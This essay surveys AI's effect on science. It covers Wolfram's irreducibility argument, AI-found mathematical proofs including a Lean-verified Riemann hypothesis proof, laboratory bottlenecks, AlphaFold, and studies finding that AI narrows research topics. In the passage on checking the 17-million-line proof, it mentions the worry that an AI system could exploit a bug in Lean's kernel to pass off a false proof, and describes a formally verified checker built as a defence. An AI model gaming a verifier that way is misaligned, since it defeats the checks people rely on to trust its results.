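Wolfram's limit applies even when scientists already know the laws that govern a system. It is easiest to see in a cellular automaton, a grid of black and white squares that a simple rule fills in row by row. In one example, the first row is white except for one black square, and a square in any later row is black if exactly one of the squares to its upper left and upper right is black. The pattern looks intricate but is symmetrical, so the two squares that decide the colour of the centre square always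 match. The centre square is therefore white in every row after the first, and anyone can give its colour in the millionth row without drawing the other rows.

The rule that Wolfram made famous, rule 30, is hardly more complicated. It depends on the square directly above the new one and that square's left and right neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. If the left neighbour is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white. The first five rows are:

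```
        ■
      ■ ■ ■
    ■ ■ □ □ ■
  ■ ■ □ ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ □ □ ■ □ □ □ ■
```

The centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, and continues without any obvious pattern. The straightforward way to find its colour in the millionth row is to fill in all the earlier rows, which together contain about a trillion squares. Wolfram (2024), in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than it takes to run the process.

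Wolfram argues that processes whose outcomes can't be found without running every step are everywhere in nature. He treats everything that happens as a computation, and holds that the computations in a brain or an AI system are at most as sophisticated as those in many ordinary physical systems, so neither could systematically predict those systems faster than they unfold. He proposes this as a principle and hasn't proved it. Whether there is a shortcut for predicting rule 30, a simple program he studied, is a mathematical question, and in 2019 he offered a prize for the answer. But computer scientists proved in the 1960s that some problems take a large number of steps by any method, so limits of this general kind exist.

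Irreducibility limits how many steps a researcher can skip, but it doesn't limit how quickly each step can be computed. A computer can simulate a million years of planetary motion in far less time. Faster machines would therefore help even with an irreducible process, if its steps are simple enough to simulate.

Chaos is a separate obstacle. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements keep growing, so even somebody who computes every step ends up with the wrong answer. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. Rule 30 doesn't have this problem, because anyone can write down its first row exactly.

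### Wolfram's tests of neural networks

Wolfram also tested whether neural networks could find shortcuts. He trained one with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton to predict the bottom half of each pattern from the top half. It did well where the pattern was simple but got the details wrong elsewhere. Another network had to predict the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity, and it also succeeded only in the simpler cases.

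These results are probably out of date. The automaton network was tiny even by the standards of 2024, and Wolfram writes that better systems might improve his results dramatically and conceivably change his broader conclusions. A research agent of 2026 would instead write a program that runs the rule. It would get every square right, but it would have to do the full computation, as Wolfram says of any AI that can run the rule. Bigger networks may find shortcuts that his missed, but only where shortcuts exist.

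His doubts about mathematics have turned out to be less accurate. He expected irreducibility to make it hard for AI to help much at the frontier, and found it hard to imagine that a system trained on earlier work would contribute much to truly new mathematics. AI systems have since proved research-level theorems, including the result about the Navier–Stokes equations. Some proofs may still be out of reach, but AI can find more of them than he expected.

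### Useful approximations

Scientists rarely need every detail of a system. Nobody can follow each molecule in a tank of gas, but the pressure obeys a simple law. Wolfram calls such regularities pockets of reducibility. He argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many of them, and that science has always worked within them. He thinks AlphaFold succeeds partly because biologists want the general shape of a protein rather than the exact position of every atom. In the examples he shows, its predictions match experiments well for simple structures but often much less well for complicated ones.

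Weather forecasting suggests that some of these pockets are large. Wolfram thought that neural networks might predict some aspects of the weather, but would typically fail on questions outside a pocket. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, a network trained on decades of weather records, beat the leading conventional model on most measures of a ten-day forecast and took less than a minute to run. It avoided most of the computation that meteorologists had been doing, though chaos still limits how far ahead it can forecast.

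An approximation can help even when the answer has to be exact. In another experiment, Wolfram gave a network two short strings of letters and a set of rules for rewriting one into the other, much as a mathematician gets from axioms to a theorem. When the network wrote out the whole route, it made illegal moves. He then had it only estimate how far each legal move would leave it from the goal, and it reached the goal through valid steps, though by a slightly longer route than necessary.

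## Where research gets stuck in mathematics and in the laboratory

Wolfram's network could safely guess because the computer restricted it to legal moves. Few sciences work like that. In mathematics and much of theoretical computer science, a machine can propose an answer, test it and try again entirely in software, whereas a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. If slow steps limit how fast research moves, AI should by now have sped up fields like mathematics much more than fields like biology.

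### A cycle that fits inside a computer

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve runs the research cycle in its simplest form. A language model changes a program, the computer runs the new version, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the cycle repeats. DeBardeleben lists among its results a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best method known for the previous 56 years needs 49.

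On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Paul Erdős's famous 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. In August, OpenAI published ten more results, in fields from coding theory to cryptography. According to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the computing needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at the prices customers pay.

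On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. DeBardeleben reports that they form 372 families of related results and that the company had given its model about 4,000 open problems. If each family settles one problem, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At that rate, one copy running continuously could have produced all 372 in about a month and a half, not counting time spent on failed attempts.

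*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, shows that many of these problems were important. One family of manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to hard problems. Suppose a museum wants to place guards at as few corridor junctions as possible, with a guard on at least one end of every corridor. A simple method never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards. Related proofs in the family show that guaranteeing anything better is as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Another manuscript shows that five colours aren't enough to colour a plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Previously, people had ruled out only four.

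Twenty days later OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Waves sometimes pile up in one place, as sunlight does in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Sogge conjectured that the most extreme focusing is always brief, so at a typical moment waves are much less concentrated than at the worst one. His conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space needles pointing in every direction can take up. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) recounts that mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. The model proved both conjectures in every dimension.

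These releases went from one result in May to 372 families in October. That increase isn't a growth rate, because OpenAI chose when to publish and which problems to try, and because a minor lemma counts as much as a famous conjecture in the total.

The degree–diameter table of largest known networks has a longer history. It gained 192 new records in 2026, but DeBardeleben warns that people reported earlier records less completely, so the surge may look steeper than it was. The count also includes records that were beaten within months. Only 80 entries changed, and each holds one current record, so at most 80 of the new records still stood in October. A new record may also beat the old one by a single node. The number of changed entries is better evidence than the number of records, and nearly two thirds of the table changed in about nine months.

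### What the Riemann hypothesis is

The year's most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 and that the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for a proof.

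The Riemann hypothesis concerns the prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers. Near a large number x, the share of numbers that are prime is about 1 divided by the natural logarithm of x, or about one in 14 near a million. Adding up these shares gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any number. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. If true, the hypothesis limits how large this error can become.

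Riemann studied the error with the zeta function. For any s above 1, it is the endless sum on the left below. Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for every prime:

1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … = 1/(1 − 1/2^s) × 1/(1 − 1/3^s) × 1/(1 − 1/5^s) × …

Each factor on the right is an endless sum, 1 + 1/p^s + 1/p^(2s) + …, where p is the prime. Multiplying these sums produces the term 1/n^s exactly once for every positive whole number n, because there is only one way to write a number as a product of primes. Mathematicians can therefore learn a great deal about primes by studying the zeta function.

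Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which causes no difficulty, and also at infinitely many other points. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimate, and the wave's height grows roughly as x raised to the power of the zero's real part. If the real part is 1/2, the wave grows tenfold when x grows a hundredfold. If it were 0.9, the wave would grow 63-fold and would eventually be much larger than the waves from zeros with smaller real parts.

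The Riemann hypothesis is that every one of these zeros has a real part of exactly 1/2. This would keep the error as small as possible, because any zero with a real part below 1/2 has a partner with a real part above 1/2. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as giving the best possible bound on the difference between the count of primes and the estimate.

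In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error for any x above about 2,700 is less than √x times the natural logarithm of x, divided by 8π. When x is 1 followed by 24 zeros, the error is at most 2.2 trillion in a count of about 18 sextillion primes, or roughly one part in eight billion. Until November, this bound depended on an unproved hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers a family of related functions that describe primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7.

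Three months earlier, Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a new result on a related question. The successful proof took more human effort than most of the October results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude through months of attempts, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

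### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no paper. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes. No referee could read that much, but mathematicians certified the proof within about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

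1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement and found a match.
4. Several checkers, by different programmers, went through an exported copy of the proof, where malicious code in the original could not interfere.

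In the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, people have to understand only the statement, which is one line long. Computers can check the rest quickly. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another took just over three minutes on 64.

Earlier in the year, some people had worried that an AI system might exploit a bug in a proof checker to pass off a false proof. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to accept or reject proofs, and AI models had become very good at finding bugs in it. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in this way without instructions, but he spent part of his parental leave writing a new checker. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and he had just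 finished it when Alpöge's proof arrived.

Checking is no longer the slow step for proofs in Lean, but a proof must first be translated into Lean. OpenAI's model did this in a day for local smoothing. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the formal version of a result about quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together, was ready four weeks after the written proof. Many, but not all, of the results in the October collection have a Lean version, and OpenAI warns in its notes that some of those without one may contain errors.

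Proofs in ordinary language still need readers to check them, although AI can help. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. The draft had no computer-checked version, and Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours.

### Reading and using the results

Alpöge tried to produce a version of his proof that people could read, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Reading it at 50 pages a day would take almost 14 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years, according to Torres.

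Mathematicians can quickly absorb a single result from a machine. Nine of them wrote a commentary on the May result, and within weeks people had substantially improved the result itself. Giving every family in the October collection the same attention would take more than 3,300 commentators, many of them specialists in the same few subjects. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

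OpenAI has partly accepted this. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it now describes its manuscripts as "raw research data". It has asked outside experts to organise groups that will study the results, and has promised money for workshops and conferences. It is holding back the manuscripts on quantum chromodynamics for now, on the advice of one of these groups, led by the Nobel-winning physicist David Gross.

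Slow absorption of proofs limits what people understand, but it need not delay the next proof. Over the past century mathematicians have proved many theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". In November all of these, including Schoenfeld's, became unconditional, and nobody had to understand Alpöge's argument first. An AI system can likewise use a theorem in a Lean library without going through its proof. But if a proof's important ideas stay buried in 17 million lines, people can't apply them to a different problem, and it isn't clear how well machines could either.

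Disproving a hypothesis can create more work than proving it. The October announcement included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that the time needed to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Hundreds of papers had relied on it to argue that other problems are hard, and specialists will now have to work out which of those conclusions they can support by other means. The three people who agreed to lead the study of the result, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis, insisted that their involvement didn't certify the claim. They wanted others to be able to reconstruct it, question it and build on it.

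### Knowing which questions matter

*Research with AI Agents* (Lotz and Wenzel, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao fears a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. Mathematicians learn which problems are deep partly from how long they go unsolved, and failed attempts show where existing methods break down. If anyone can settle most questions with a prompt, the field loses this information, and the few questions with far-reaching consequences become harder to identify. Tao thinks people will still have to find them.

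At the end of 2026, some problems were clearly still harder for AI than others. OpenAI's model left roughly nine out of ten problems unsolved, and the Riemann hypothesis took months when other results took hours. The cost of an AI proof could become a new measure of difficulty, which would be easier to compare than the reputations of old problems. It would not measure importance, though, because a tedious calculation can cost more to produce than an influential idea that somebody thought to ask for.

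The supply of questions could also limit research. The 4,000 problems OpenAI used came from a stock that people had built up over many decades, and somebody had already stated each one precisely enough to solve. Erdős alone posed thousands. Machines that answer hundreds of such questions a month use up the stock much faster than mathematicians add to it. Much important mathematics has also consisted of finding a new definition or noticing that two subjects are connected, and a list of solved problems doesn't include that work. AI might do it too, but its record on famous conjectures is weak evidence of whether it can.

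### Faster scientists, waiting experiments

Outside mathematics, the most detailed evidence comes from Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science: Early Insights*. They examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, compiled an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. Respondents estimated that it saves them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

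Nearly nine in ten researchers who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter, according to the study's co-leader, Mihai Codreanu, in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Suppose a researcher with a 40-hour week saves seven hours and uses a quarter of them for checking. The same work then takes just under 35 hours, so the researcher can do about 15 percent more. That is a useful gain for one technology, but far short of the tenfold speed-up that the heads of AI companies forecast. It also applies only to work limited by the researcher's time, not to work that has to wait for an experiment.

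In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), about 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said that their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Close to a quarter of all those surveyed named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, as did about a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses was reported by 41 percent.

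A growing backlog of untested hypotheses fits the weak-link account, but the extra hypotheses can still be useful. For example, a laboratory might come up with ten hypotheses a month and test them all, usually finding that one is right. If AI raises the number to 15, of equal quality, but the laboratory can still test only ten, it will have 60 untested hypotheses after a year. If it chooses which ones to test at random, it will make no more discoveries than before. If it could always tell which were most promising, it would make up to 50 percent more discoveries with the same equipment.

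How much scientists gain therefore depends on how good the new hypotheses are and how well scientists can sort them. The study didn't measure quality, but Codreanu suspects that many of the hypotheses are worth considering, and he is optimistic that AI can help rank them. He says the hard part is deciding what to rank them by, since the easiest hypothesis to test may also be the least interesting.

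These figures may overstate how useful AI is. Most of the researchers behind the study work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI, and they recruited the scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. Commercial interest is less likely to explain the finding about bottlenecks, because it gives customers a reason to expect less from the product. But when scientists say that a bottleneck moved, AI may not be the cause, since budgets and staffing changed over the same two years.

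Some sciences fall between mathematics and the laboratory because their data already exist. Lotz and Wenzel describe SPARK, a system from Cologne that studies images of tumours. A language model proposes features of the tissue that might matter and writes code to measure them. The system tries the code on ten small pieces of an image, and if the code fails, a second AI agent gets up to three attempts to repair it. Researchers could predict a genetic property of the tumour from the resulting measurements. This cycle requires no new experiments. However, SPARK could build its hypotheses only from a few kinds of cell and tissue that pathologists had marked beforehand, which limited what it could find.

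### Robots, simulations and AlphaFold

If experiments are holding a field back, an obvious remedy is to automate them too. In a closed-loop laboratory, an AI system proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the result to choose the next one. In an early example from 2020, a robot at the University of Liverpool moved around an ordinary chemistry laboratory looking for better catalysts. It carried out 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures about six times as active as the ones it started with.

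The robot succeeded less because of its speed than because an algorithm learned from each batch which mixtures to try next. The search involved ten variables, and trying just five values of each in every combination would have taken nearly ten million experiments, or more than 300 years at the robot's pace. Closed-loop laboratories can thus help researchers both run more experiments and choose better ones.

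Results from automated laboratories can still be hard to interpret. In 2023, researchers at an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists spent months re-examining the data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products, which were probably known materials.

Automated laboratories still cannot run most experiments. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, tells Hall that people can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. DeBardeleben thinks they work best where samples, procedures and instruments can follow a standard pattern. They would be of little use to a geologist with a single core from a lake bed or an astronomer waiting for a supernova.

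Simulation can also relieve the laboratory by ruling out candidates before anyone makes them. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut the list to 40. The programme can afford to make six, and there is only enough instrument time to test two. Doubling the number of proposals would not allow more measurements, although the two materials tested might be better.

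AlphaFold is the best test of what happens when AI removes a slow step. Over about half a century, biologists had worked out the shapes of some 200,000 proteins and protein complexes by experiment. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists kept doing experiments, and an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind has publicised, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. One likely reason is that an approximate shape makes the measurements easier to interpret. Productive laboratories may also have adopted the tool sooner, which would account for part of the difference.

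The number of known shapes has therefore grown a thousandfold, while the next step has improved much less. Gains further along are harder to see. American regulators approved roughly 50 new drugs a year both before and after AlphaFold, but this isn't a fair test yet, because a drug that chemists started to design in 2021 would rarely be on the market by 2026. Even so, a protein's shape is only one of many things a drug developer needs to know. Codreanu points out that a prediction about what a protein does still needs a test in a living system.

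Rentosertib, a candidate drug for a lung disease, has got further than most. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months. Tests in people began in 2021. Lotz and Wenzel report that in 2026 the drug was approaching the last phase of trials after a positive result in the second. Suppose a drug normally takes four years to design and eight to test. Cutting design to one year would shorten the whole process from twelve years to nine, and even instant design would leave eight years of testing.

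Better drug design could still do more than these figures suggest, by changing which drugs enter trials. About nine in ten candidates that reach human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, trials with the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many successful drugs, even if none finished sooner. Too few AI-designed drugs have completed trials for anyone to know whether they fail less often.

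## Whether AI widens or narrows what science explores

AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of far more proteins than biologists can study, so biologists still have to choose which ones to work on. AI may influence what scientists in every field choose to study. If it steers them all towards the same questions, they will run out of discoveries to make in that area sooner and may never make those in other areas.

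Rescher's law can be used to illustrate how many discoveries scientists might miss by concentrating on one area. Suppose a science has ten areas, and each yields ten first-rate discoveries for every tenfold increase in the total effort spent on it. Scientists who spend 1,000 units of effort on one area make 30 discoveries. If they spend 100 units on each of the ten areas, they make 20 in each, or 200 in total. But if nine of the areas contain nothing to find, spreading out yields only 20 discoveries, while concentrating on the right area yields 30. Concentration therefore suits scientists who know where the discoveries are, but Lem's argument about the lottery was that scientists usually don't know this.

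### The study of 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is one of the largest studies of AI's effect on the breadth of research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. It excludes mathematics and computer science, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

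The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. Twelve experts then labelled a sample of 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers. BERT scored 0.875 out of 1 against their labels, on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't. Teams that used AI were smaller, mainly because they had fewer junior members.

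To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 coordinates, which place papers on similar subjects close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, then measured the distance from each batch's centre to its furthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields.

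The abstract describes this as a 4.63 percent fall in the volume of topics studied, but the figure is a difference in distance, not a share of topics. If papers varied in two independent directions, a radius 4.63 percent shorter would enclose about 9 percent less area. In ten directions, it would enclose about 38 percent less volume. The study also compares AI papers with other papers, rather than science before AI with science after it. AI papers narrow science only if they replace more varied ones, not if scientists write them in addition to their usual work. They make up 0.75 percent of the literature, so they can't have replaced much yet.

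Hao and colleagues also measured scientists' engagement with one another by how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. They found that this happened 22 percent less often when the earlier work used AI. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's results.

A less worrying explanation is that AI papers attract readers from many fields. If a geologist and a cancer researcher both cite a paper on classifying images, they have no reason to cite each other. The study's own results support this, since papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of research (3.46 percent) than those citing other papers. As evidence of duplicated work, Hao and colleagues point out that the most similar pairs of papers that didn't cite each other were much more alike than the most similar pairs that did.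 But their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the most similar pairs in a larger sample tend to be more alike anyway.

### Cause, selection and the kind of AI

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They found similar career gains when they compared scientists who had started from similar positions, and they take this as a sign that AI itself contributes. But ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new methods sooner. Hao and colleagues also count anyone who has published an AI paper as a user in their career data. Prolific authors have more chances to qualify, so users would look more productive even if AI did nothing for them. For example, if 1 percent of papers used AI at random, an author of 30 papers would have a 26 percent chance of counting as a user, while an author of three papers would have a 3 percent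 chance.

AI papers cluster in areas with plenty of data, and an area's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority explain almost none of this pattern. Methods that need a lot of data are only useful where the data exist, so AI papers would cover a narrower range of topics even if no scientist had changed subject to use AI. Hao and colleagues worry that career rewards will then draw scientists away from questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena originated.

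Most of the AI in the study is also fairly old. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise images. The results since 2023 show the same pattern but are preliminary. The study also wouldn't count a chemist as an AI user if they asked a chatbot for ideas but didn't mention it in the abstract.

Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* predicts that language models will make the narrowing worse. When someone finds a type of paper that gets past reviewers, others copy it until it becomes a genre, as happened with survey experiments in political science, and language models are very good at reproducing genres. This mechanism is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure it. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) says the narrowing isn't necessarily bad.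 Hao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that more overlap could help scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions.

AI can also supply the missing data. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a study by Hill and Stein, who found that after the release of AlphaFold 2, basic research increased more on proteins whose structures had been unknown than on those whose structures were already known. This is better evidence about cause than a comparison between scientists who use AI and those who don't, because AlphaFold changed what scientists knew about some proteins much more than others. It shows that AI can lead researchers to work in neglected areas if it makes those areas easier to study.

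The same paper describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which the effect depends on how capable the AI is. Moderately capable AI fills gaps between things people already know, which makes it easier for scientists to stay in familiar areas. Very capable AI can bridge larger gaps, so scientists choose more novel projects. But in Gans's model this can slow growth, because discoveries that lie far apart support each other less.

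### Novel papers in a narrow literature

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, reach a more favourable conclusion from over a million publications. They call a paper creative if it is both novel and highly cited, and find that AI papers are 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity. This is a large advantage, since only one paper in ten ranks that high overall.

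The kind of novelty in a paper depends on how scientists use AI. Some apply an existing model, for example by running a standard image classifier on photographs of galaxies. Their papers tend to combine existing knowledge in unusual ways but introduce fewer new phrases. Ding and colleagues treat new phrases as a sign of new concepts. Other scientists adapt a model to their problem, for example by redesigning a network to respect the symmetries of a molecule. Their papers introduce more new phrases and have the greatest impact.

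These results are compatible with the narrowing Hao and colleagues report. If a hundred teams each apply the same new network to the same public dataset, their papers may closely resemble each other even though each combines things that people had rarely combined before. Citations may also account for part of the advantage in creativity. AI papers in the *Nature* study received nearly twice as many citations a year as others, perhaps partly because AI is popular.

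In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) think the extra citations are unwarranted. They used a language model to classify the methods described in the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024, so that papers that only discuss AI wouldn't count as using it. Research that used AI was concentrated in a few topics, mostly with strong ties to computer science, and relied heavily on conventional statistics. This concentration supports the finding of narrowing with a different method and a much wider range of fields, although both studies use the same database, OpenAlex.

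Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that journals retract AI-based papers considerably more often, except in computer science and some other fields of physical science and engineering. Errors could explain this, and Kapoor and Narayanan's work on data leakage suggests that there are many. But AI-based papers may also be retracted more often because more readers are there to notice mistakes, or because fraudulent papers follow fashionable topics. Retractions are therefore better evidence of a problem with quality than with breadth.

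Ding and colleagues cite a finding that research proposals written with help from newer AI were more likely to win money from the US National Institutes of Health but differed less from earlier research. If funders reward such proposals, scientists have a reason to write more of them.

### Ideas from research agents

Studies of published papers can't separate the AI from the scientist who used it. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, removed the scientist by having research agents propose ideas by themselves:

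1. They grouped papers into 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power.
2. They gave an agent five related papers from one area and asked for a new research idea. Most agents could also search for other papers from the same period or earlier.
3. They repeated this with five kinds of agent and five language models, and obtained 219,655 usable ideas.
4. They compared the ideas with the starting papers and with later human papers that cited at least one of them.

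The instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". Even so, the agents did worse than people on all four measures:

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's commonest keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
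| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were 7.5 percent less varied than human papers and stayed about a fifth closer to the papers they started from. Both figures are based on how much two texts differ in meaning, with zero for texts that match. AI ideas were less varied than human papers in every field except mathematics. Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas addressed a question that was not in the starting papers, but 90.4 percent included a new method.

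Some of these comparisons favour people. An agent had to build on all five papers, whereas a human paper counted as later work if it cited one of them, perhaps in passing. The agents' ideas may also look more alike because language models have a recognisable style. The citation score is the weakest measure. Nobody can cite an unpublished idea, so Tang and Yang gave each idea the average score of the 20 human papers most similar to it. When they tested this method on human papers, it predicted a paper's own citations only weakly, with a correlation of 0.155.

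Four of the five models were small, and none was among the strongest available at the end of 2026. But a stronger model might not have done better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five, matched people on the citation score but produced the least varied ideas.

The agents also worked separately, so none could avoid an idea that another had already proposed. Twenty scientists who each asked the same system the same question would have this problem. Someone who ran all twenty agents could show each one what the others had suggested, or assign them to different areas, which is much harder with human researchers. Heidari and Mohseni similarly suggest that more capable systems could make up for the narrowing by deliberately varying their assumptions and methods. Tang and Yang didn't test whether coordination would help.

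### What scientists do with AI hypotheses

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addressed, and removed the original hypotheses. They then asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses, and invited the preprints' authors to rate five of them for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

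The diversity of hypotheses depended on the type of model. Models that reply immediately proposed similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed hypotheses about as varied as the authors' own. This is the best evidence that language models need not narrow science, although it measures variety in answers to the same puzzle, not in the choice of puzzle.

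But it was rare for any model to propose that an expected effect doesn't exist. People do so in only 0.8 percent of papers, and the models did so even less often. In about nine out of ten cases where a paper did contain such a hypothesis, no model proposed a matching one. This matters for exploration because other scientists can stop searching in the wrong place once they see a convincing negative result. Journals publish few negative results, so the models may have learned this tendency from the literature.

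The scientists' preferences could also narrow research. They most preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work, and a hypothesis's probability counted more than twice as much as its novelty. If half of an AI system's suggestions were familiar, and scientists pursued 40 percent of those but only 10 percent of the rest, unfamiliar ideas would make up only a fifth of the research. Bao and colleagues think such selection may explain why the literature contracts even when the models' suggestions are diverse.

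Replacing the scientists with AI judges would cause a different problem, because the AI judges gave almost every idea a moderately high score, while experts scored weak ideas harshly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' own hypotheses only 4.36. If AI both proposed and selected the ideas, its judges could therefore rate research as very original even if it explored little that was new.

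The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. The most cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated their quality no lower. Each model had only one attempt, whereas scientists who use AI can ask it to try again. The sociologist James Evans co-wrote both this study and the one in *Nature*, so their similar findings about the wider literature are not fully independent.

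### Combining old concepts and forming new ones

In Charles Jones's model of recipes, the breadth of science depends on the available ingredients as well as on how well people search for ways to combine them. Discovery can continue at a steady rate only if the set of ingredients, which includes concepts such as energy and the gene, keeps growing. An AI system that could only combine existing concepts might search the combinations much faster than people do, but it would depend on people for new concepts.

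Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks this is roughly where AI stood in 2025. In *The Einstein AI model*, he responds to Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. He writes that he was an excellent student because he could answer any question a professor set, but a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. AI developers train and test models on questions with known answers, so he expects them to get "a country of yes-men on servers". Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth moves round the Sun, which contradicted nearly everything written on the subject.

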